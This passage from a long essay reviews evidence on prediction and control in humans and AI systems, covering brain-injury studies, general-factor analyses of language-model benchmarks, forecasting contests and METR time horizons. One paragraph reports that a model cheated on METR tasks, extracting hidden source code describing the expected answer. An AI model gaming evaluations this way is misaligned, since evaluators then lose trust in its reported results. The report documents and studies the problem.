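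Damasio's group also tried to reproduce EVR's problem with a card game. Two decks pay $100 per card but carry such heavy penalties that players lose money on them overall, while the other two pay $50 per card and make players money. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, but patients with damage like EVR's mostly keep choosing the bad ones. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) reported that some patients kept choosing the bad decks even after they could say which ones they were.

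The order of the cards may explain this apparent case of prediction without control. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to learn to avoid them. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards to remove the early wins, such patients chose about as well as healthy people. They may have had trouble reversing a learned preference, which is a narrower problem than a general failure to act on predictions.

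### Forecasters and intelligence tests

Among people without brain injuries, good forecasters tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about world events over two years. Reasoning scores correlated with accuracy at about 0.2. How often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy considerably better.

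The volunteers were more intelligent than average, and their narrower range of intelligence would weaken the correlation. Effort also helped, since someone who reads the news every day has an advantage over a cleverer person who answers once and never revisits the question. Deciding when to revisit a question takes some control over one's own thinking, so a forecasting tournament doesn't measure prediction alone.

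*IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025) used a less select sample and compared older English people's estimates of their chances of living to a certain age with the probabilities in official life tables. The errors of people with the lowest IQs were more than twice as large as those of people with the highest. But life tables give average chances, so a person who knows that his heart is failing is right to give a different estimate.

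### Stanovich on rational action

Keith Stanovich argues that intelligent people can still make foolish decisions because they may have the capacity to reason through a decision but not the disposition to start. IQ tests measure the capacity fairly well, but mostly don't measure the disposition. People taking an intelligence test are told that there is a problem, what counts as a solution and that they should try hard. In everyday life, they have to notice for themselves that a decision needs thought, and then override the answer that comes to mind first.

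In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher admissions-test scores were about as prone as others to many well-known errors. These included errors of prediction, such as ignoring how common a disease is when judging whether a patient has it, and errors of choice, such as sitting through a bad film because one has paid for the ticket. Many of the experiments gave each person only one version of a problem, so nothing alerted them to the bias. This supports Stanovich's view that noticing a problem is a separate skill.

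Stanovich's own attempt to measure rationality makes the separation between rationality and cognitive ability look smaller. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak presented a long test of rational thinking, and people's scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with their scores on a short test of cognitive ability. That is about as high as the loading of Raven's matrices on *g* in one large battery. The rationality test also contains a lot of probability and scientific reasoning, which people can learn at school, and relatively little that requires them to get anything done.

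*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, comes closer to measuring control. The researchers gave adults seven decision-making tasks and asked them about mishaps that better decisions might have prevented, such as missing a flight. People who did well on the tasks reported fewer mishaps, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability. The reports may be unreliable, and some people have fewer opportunities for mishaps because, for example, they never fly. Still, the result is some evidence that good decisions depend on more than IQ.

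### The same task or different ones

The correlation between prediction and control depends heavily on whether the tests concern the same thing. In MicroDYN, where people explore and then steer one small system, it is 0.84 after correcting for measurement error. Forecasting world events and doing a job well have much less in common. Intelligence correlates at about 0.2 with forecasting and, on the more cautious estimate, about 0.3 with job performance. If intelligence were the only link between the two, they would correlate at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of people tested would raise this figure, and shared habits such as diligence could raise it further, but probably not close to 0.84. Ruth's forecasts of the traffic should therefore be a better guide to whether she will catch her plane than her forecasts of elections.

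Brain damage can still impair one of the two capacities more than the other. EVR and the patients on the shopping street could say what to do but failed to do it. The opposite pattern is rarer, but Squire and Frambach (1990) found something like it in people with amnesia. In the first session, people with amnesia learned to run the sugar factory as well as healthy people did, although they remembered much less about it afterwards. In a later session, the healthy people performed better, so conscious knowledge eventually helped.

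Prediction and control in people therefore seem to be correlated but partly separable, though the evidence for the correlation is stronger. The amnesic patients ran a factory with one input and one fixed target, while EVR had to manage jobs, marriages and money, so their failures could reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the capacities they had lost. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same small system and ask them first to predict its behaviour and then to control it as the target changes.

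## Whether AI systems share one general factor

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by comparing the benchmark scores of many systems, mostly language models. This follows the approach used in human studies, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

### Models as test-takers

Psychologists who test adults sample a population that exists independently of their research, but language models don't form a population in that sense. Companies build each model to outdo the last, often by modifying an existing one, and researchers choose which models to include in a study. That choice alone can create a correlation between scores on different tests. Suppose that scores in mathematics and translation are uncorrelated among the models released in any one year, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models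 from two years, and the later models average 4 points higher on both, the correlation is 0.8. Age can have the same effect in studies of children. Twelve-year-olds beat six-year-olds at both vocabulary and the long jump, which is one reason psychologists compare children with others of the same age.

Benchmarks also differ from mental tests. Developers work to raise their models' scores on popular benchmarks, and a model may have seen some of the answers in training. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can't separate them and researchers move on to a harder one, so few models have been tested on the same set. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but could find scores for less than half of the model-benchmark pairs.

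A group of weak models could have a very strong general factor, so finding one is not evidence that AI is close to matching an educated adult.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A rule that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The researchers called them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with language modelling.

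Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data badly. One standard measure of misfit was 0.26, and researchers usually want it below about 0.08. A second statistical method found nearly the same three groups of tasks, which supports the grouping a little. But three correlated factors can still have a general factor above them, as Thurstone's primary abilities did.

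David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). According to Krakauer, they analysed 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They used the broader term "artificial general ability" because the models might be displaying achievement, meaning what they have learned, without the capacity to solve new problems that "intelligence" implies.

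### How much one number explains

Later studies mostly find that one dimension dominates, but their estimates of how much of the variance it explains differ. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

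Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the scores followed a bell curve, two benchmarks from the same category would rank about a fifth of model pairs in opposite orders, and two from different categories about a quarter. Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend on which models were tested on each benchmark. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

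In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explained about half the variance, the lowest recent estimate, and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. A second component was borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

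This analysis covers a wider mix of tasks than most of the others, which probably lowers the share. But many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. This may make similar models look more alike than they are, so the true share could be even lower.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the largest sample, more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard for open models. They compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred one in which performance on every question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. When they used this structure to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, with both left out of the analysis, it was correct 95 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors were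 equally accurate but fitted the correlations worse.

The four thousand models also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many are modified copies or mixtures of a small number of originals. Hardy and colleagues corrected for some of this overlap when they estimated each model's general factor. Their ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent remained in the top 1 percent of the new ranking. A strong general factor can separate good models from bad ones and still be of little use for choosing the best.

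### Krakauer's falling general factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80 percent among models released in the following six months and 64 percent among those released later.

The 64 percent comes from only four models. If four models had purely random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for roughly 60 percent of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the 64 percent figure can't be tested. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the first two periods, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 percent. This is better evidence, though seven models is still a small sample. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, which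 may explain part of the fall, because scores that bunch near the top of a test correlate less. No second factor passed Krakauer's significance test in any sample large enough for it.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain one capability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce almost exactly this average even without such a trade-off. If a pupil's average across five subjects is subtracted from each of her marks, the remainders add up to zero, so if she is above her average in history, she must be below it in some other subject. When all five subjects vary equally, the remainders have an average correlation of −0.25. Krakauer's five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it was very similar to subtracting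 each model's average.

Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with writing code (0.53). This is weak evidence of two smaller factors below the general one, because the sample had only 19 models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

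$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

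On the original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5. If the difficulty is 1, it predicts 86 and 99 percent. The same difference in capability produces a gap of about 64 points on the harder benchmark and 13 on the easier one, so it looks much smaller in raw scores on an easy test. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is, which lets the index compare models tested on only one of them.

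Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. The zero and the units are arbitrary, as with IQ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions also determine the sizes of the gaps between scores, and that people choose benchmarks in response to existing models. If so, a sudden acceleration in the index could partly reflect a change in the tests.

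The index can't be used as evidence that capability is one quantity, because its formula is built on that assumption. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the single number accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variance in scores. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that relies on images, and Google's Gemini models doing the reverse. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very good in its field.

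### Adding people to the scale

A single capability number fits the scores even less well when people take the tests too. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy, but without specialist training they do no better than chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many models have the opposite profile. Suppose a person gets 95 percent on the puzzles and 25 percent on the science, and a model gets 40 and 85 percent. The index's formula predicts that whichever has the higher capability will score higher on every benchmark, so it cannot fit both sets of scores, whatever difficulties and slopes it gives the benchmarks. Keeping people on the scale requires leaving out the tests that cause the conflict. One attempt dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy.

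In late August 2026, the same researchers published a version with four capabilities per test-taker, which they call axes. The expected score is

$$c_b+(1-c_b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk}-d_b$$

where $c_b$ is the score from guessing, $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on axis *k*, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark *b* draws on that axis, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. Levels add up, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. The researchers also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every skill at once, but the calculation never settled on an answer.

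They entered people as nine tiers, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. The axes got their names afterwards, from the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluid intelligence** | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027 |
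| **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** | GPQA, FrontierMath, biology and chemistry tests | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| **Agentic capabilities** | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| **Legacy question-answering** | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people on paper | None |

Two of these rows are less informative than they look. On the science axis, every model since 2023 scores above every human tier, including models that were clearly not good scientists, because the benchmarks reward knowing a little about everything. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field got 43 percent, against 81 percent for the best model. The human lead on the legacy axis is an artefact, because nobody has run those old benchmarks on recent models.

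The four-axis model predicts held-out scores much better than a single-axis model does, but only 6 percent of the test-taker and benchmark pairs have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so few scores, many different sets of axes fit equally well, and repeated runs gave different axes until the researchers added two assumptions.

The first assumption is that higher human tiers are at least as good as lower ones on every axis, so an expert is never worse than a generalist at anything. The second is a weaker expectation that each new release in a family of models improves on the one before. Both are reasonable, but neither is a finding, and the second makes it more likely that models will appear to improve at everything together.

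Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which has the same axes but places the human tiers differently. In these four runs, the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human tier on the agentic axis. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so the forecasts in the table are less certain than their dates suggest. Forecasts for the agentic axis are the least certain because its human tiers depend on a handful of measurements.

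Other research also suggests that people and models differ in more than their overall performance. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from neuropsychology. People found pattern puzzles much easier as pictures than as strings of symbols, while the models generally did better with text. In a search task, people mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models were given the full record, but several still did very badly when it came as a picture. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which conditions were hardest about as closely as people resembled one another. This comparison is rough because the study had only eleven human volunteers.

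### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and that ability is the only thing developers can raise. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which all improve because customers want them all and developers work on each separately.

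The simplest alternative to both is the passage of time. Krakauer found that a model's release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance on each of five benchmarks. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, but all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so time explains part of the general factor but not all of it.

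Removing the effect of release date doesn't remove the effect of size, however, because companies release large and small models in the same month. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for scale. When he accounted for scale separately, the dominant factor disappeared and his statistical model fit the data better. Hardy and colleagues kept a general factor but also found that it was closely tied to size. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, raised the general factor by 1.05. The same increase changed five of the six benchmark-specific factors by between −0.08 and 0.13, and raised the sixth, for a benchmark that depends heavily on knowledge, by 0.52.

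Model size could be a common cause of AI systems' abilities without being an ability itself, like the heart in the decathlon. If enlarging a model improves it at everything with no further effort, developers have at least one lever of the kind we would expect in the deep world. These studies only compare existing models, though, and developers who can afford a larger model can usually afford better data and more careful training too.

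Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but data that every model shares can't explain why some models are better than others. Differences in the amount or quality of their training text could. That explanation would resemble Thomson's theory, with facts and techniques in place of his bonds. Researchers could test it by training models of equal size on different texts and checking which abilities vary together, but none of these analyses does so.

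Some direct evidence also supports the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be odd if improving one ability improved them all. Among the models that Hardy and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor (by 1.82) and lower on a factor for reasoning about stories (by 1.03), but their scores on the general factor were almost the same as those of other models.

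A better test would use a new benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. In the deep world, the best general models should also do best on it. Epoch AI likes this idea but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual, and benchmarks that make the top models look bad attract more attention, which would bias the sample. Small samples are also a problem. Scores on the picture puzzles used by Haznitrama and colleagues correlated at only 0.09 with a general average, but with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. That range is too wide to show whether the puzzles measure a separate ability.

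The most plausible reading is that AI systems share a general factor but also differ in more specific abilities. Scale seems to improve most abilities at once, and targeted training then gives models different strengths. The evidence doesn't rule out either a single factor or several separate ones, and the balance could shift if developers come to rely less on scale.

### Looking for control among the factors

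Only one factor in these studies clearly measures prediction, the language-modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found. Its tasks mostly score the probabilities a model gives to the next piece of text, in effect using the logarithmic penalty. The tasks for the other factors count right answers.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model do what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. Across the 29 models, it correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a change which improves one ability may impair another. Their own figures allow a closer look, because the sample included four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 with and without tuning. These are the factor scores before and after:

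| GPT-3 version | Predicting text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada (smallest)** | −0.51 → −4.00 | −0.57 → −0.54 |
| **Babbage** | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
| **Curie** | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |
| **Davinci (largest)** | 0.13 → 0.47 | −0.02 → 3.58 |

No row of the table shows prediction getting worse while reasoning gets clearly better. The three smaller models got worse at predicting text and gained almost nothing in reasoning, while the largest reasoned much better and predicted text no worse. OpenAI also changed more than the tuning in the largest model. The table does show that skill at predicting text can change separately from skill at answering questions about it, at least in models from 2020 to 2022. But answering a mathematics question isn't control, and predicting text is only one kind of prediction.

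The agentic dimensions are closer to control, because both Epoch AI's second component and the August 2026 axis favour tasks in which a model has to choose many actions in a row to reach a stated goal. But a model that repairs software also has to predict what its changes will do. The tasks at the other end of Epoch AI's component, vision and mathematics, aren't tests of forecasting, and the work at both ends mixes prediction with search.

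Instruction-following is another candidate, since a controller has to take its goal from outside. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, it formed a factor that depended on tuning and hardly on model size. But a typical task is something like writing an answer of a certain length, which takes little exploration or planning.

Performance on agentic tasks also seems to reflect the general factor. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number accounted for 85 percent of the variance in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which come largely from tasks with many steps. Part of this agreement arises because the models span several years and newer ones are better on both measures. To separate the ability to predict the results of actions from the ability to perform a task, researchers would need to have each model forecast the results of possible actions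 in the task, score those forecasts with a proper scoring rule, and then let the model attempt the task.

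## What it means for a machine to exceed humans at prediction and at control

Suppose a machine diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and is right 80 percent of the time. On the same photographs, family doctors are right 65 percent of the time, dermatologists 78 percent, and the country's best dermatologist 88 percent. Three ordinary dermatologists who vote on each case are right 84 percent of the time. The machine exceeds the typical family doctor and the typical dermatologist, but not the best dermatologist or three ordinary ones voting together.

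The machine's lead over the typical dermatologist also depends on the conditions of the test. In her clinic she can touch the skin, ask how long the rash has been there and order a biopsy. If the test allowed her only ten seconds per photograph, its lead may only reflect speed. Since 80 percent is an average, the machine could be excellent at recognising eczema and worse than a student at recognising melanoma.

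Anyone who claims that a machine exceeds humans has to say which humans and which tasks they mean, and what time, tools and information each side gets. They also have to say whether the machine must outperform humans on average or on every task.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem where there is substantial room to improve on human performance.

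Both definitions require superiority at nearly everything, so they come close to requiring dominance and mostly don't need weights. A machine that was superhuman at forecasting but mediocre at running a company wouldn't qualify under either. Nor would a chess program, which the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls superhuman only at chess. But "virtually all" and "almost every" allow exceptions, and someone has to decide whether a machine that can't comfort a frightened child has failed at one minor problem or at a large class of them.

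The definitions differ more over which humans to compare the machine with. Bostrom didn't specify in 2014, though in 1998 he had named the best human brains in practically every field. "Any human" sets the standard at the best individual for each problem, but leaves out groups. No individual can design and build an airliner, so a machine could be far better at it than any human and still be worse than Airbus. Bostrom does consider groups when he describes a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller minds, whose combined performance must vastly exceed that of any existing system.

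Yudkowsky and Soares's exception covers cases where there are limits on how well an outcome can be predicted. It would be odd to deny that a machine was superintelligent just because it couldn't predict a fair coin toss better than a person.

Neither definition sets a time limit or a list of permitted tools. Bostrom counts a mind that does everything a human can, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence, although a person with enough years could match it. Tools are a bigger problem than time, because the best human need never do much worse than the machine if she may consult it. The comparison is therefore meaningful only if she works without it. Many human forecasters already use AI for research, so a purely human baseline is hard to find.

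### Teams of bots and teams of professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one of the more careful comparisons of human and machine forecasting. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots built on language models answered the same 99 questions. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combined the forecasts within each team, mostly by taking the median.

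Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals since the contests began. Zero would be a draw:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| **Q3 2024** | −11.3 |
| **Q4 2024** | −8.9 |
| **Q1 2025** | −17.7 |
| **Q2 2025** | −20.0 |
| **Spring 2026** | −1.25 |
| **Summer 2026** | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is a hundred times the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1 percent less. Neither result from 2026 is statistically significant. The confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could still have a modest advantage.

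The best individual forecaster in both contests was human, even though the two teams' scores had become nearly equal. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring contest, and four of them did in the summer. Larger teams of bots did not do better. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots pulled the median away from the better ones.

The spring result also depends on how the scores are combined. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, which would be a clear human victory if only wins were counted. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero.

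### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best system, from Cassi AI, was slightly behind the superforecasters' median overall but ahead of it on questions taken from prediction markets.

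The human baseline is the weak point of this comparison, because the Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. The company has a commercial interest in this objection, but the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

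On market questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price, so they can do fairly well by copying it. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), compared the forecasters on the leaderboard with those prices. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would seem to beat the price by luck alone at the usual 5 percent threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close to beating it. On these questions, a machine may have matched an elite group of people, but neither has clearly predicted better than the market.

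On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning AI, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours on it. The scoring rewards forecasters who get close to the right answer and stay there longest. This favours a program that can read the news all night, so the AI's advantage in forecasting is real but partly due to stamina.

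In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes tournaments between human and AI forecasters as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He says an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. If so, a human would lose badly with the same half hour but do much better with a week.

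Together, these results suggest that the best AI forecasting systems are roughly equal to small teams of very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They don't yet show that machines are far ahead.

### Forecasting the results of actions

Most contest questions ask what will happen, not what would follow from an action. A conditional question asks, for example, how the chance of a stock market crash changes if one party wins an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the essay thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but had no recent measurements.

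A forecaster can make a good conditional forecast and still mistake a sign for a cause, as with the hospital's drug. For example, a failing economy may be the reason the opposition wins, rather than a result of its victory. To test whether AI systems can tell signs from causes, researchers at the Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise.

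Forecasts over several years are also largely untested, since nobody has run these systems for long enough. A forecaster at the company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge in these forecasts.

### Weather and the next word

In weather forecasting, machine-learning systems are compared with other computer forecasts. Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that their system, GenCast, was more accurate than the leading European forecast on 97 percent of 1,320 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. The European forecast came from a simulation of the atmosphere's physics, which nobody can run by hand, so any meteorologist working without a computer would have been less accurate than both systems. Chaos in the atmosphere still limits both to forecasting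 about two weeks ahead.

Language models overtook people at predicting text much earlier. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. The volunteers had little practice at the task, which makes up the whole of a model's training, but people would need a remarkable amount of practice to catch up with today's models. Few people noticed, because hardly anyone needs to know exactly which word comes next. A machine can be superhuman at a prediction task and gain very little from it, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

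### Games, puzzles and robots

Chess and Go programs beat the best human players under the same rules, which makes them the clearest cases of superhuman control. But they can still lose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that found a strange strategy for beating KataGo, a leading Go program, more than 97 percent of the time. Human players could learn and use the strategy too. KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents but would have failed a test that required it to beat every strategy.

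General-purpose models have been slower at games that people find easy. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Claude model, Opus 4.7, finished the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. This shows some control over a long task, but a ten-year-old can also finish the game.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar games from scratch. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 percent with another harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals couldn't use. The benchmark's organisers found that Astra used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than human solvers, and was more efficient than the human baseline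 on 96 percent of levels.

The 62.7 percent score should be used to compare models from different companies, since every model gets the same harness. The 99.9 percent score seems more relevant to whether any machine can match people at these games, because a machine includes both a model and its software, just as a person may bring a notebook. The organisers warn that closed puzzles without chance events leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. OpenAI has since released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

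Machines have also beaten skilled humans at some physical tasks. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that an autonomous drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who steered their drones through a video link. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a robot that beat every beginner it played and slightly more than half of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. Both results are a few years old, and neither machine could do anything other than its sport. Helping in people's homes requires less speed than drone racing, but it involves coping with a different kitchen every day.

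### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an AI system can carry through. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on them. A simple version of the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls with length. If *h* is 8 hours and *k* is 1, the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks, 80 percent of the 2-hour tasks and 20 percent of the 32-hour tasks.

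A figure of eight hours describes how difficult the tasks are, on a scale supplied by human testers. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, but the model may finish in twenty minutes. It also doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with anything shorter, and it isn't a score against a human opponent.

METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This was effective control if the goal was a high score, but a failure if the goal was to write the program the task described. METR has to decide which of these goals to grade.

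By then the best models could also do nearly all the existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that developers can train a model on millions of tasks that a computer can mark, but nobody can quickly mark a research idea.

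Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the original measurements are misleading about real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show far shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest, and slower growth between June and October 2026. Real work is messier than a benchmark, but these data also depend on what employees choose to give the model, and a cautious engineer may split up a long job that the model could have done in one go. The data are therefore better evidence of how people use AI at work than of the limits of what it can do.

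Another recent test, GDPx, covers eleven fields from chip design to law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12 percent. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, each task had an eight-hour limit, every model scored zero in law, and safety filters lowered some models' scores. The published scores compare models only with each other, so a low score doesn't show that people are better. Many lawyers might also fail the law tasks in eight hours, and nearly all of them would fail at chip design.

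### Prediction and planning in the same 43 worlds

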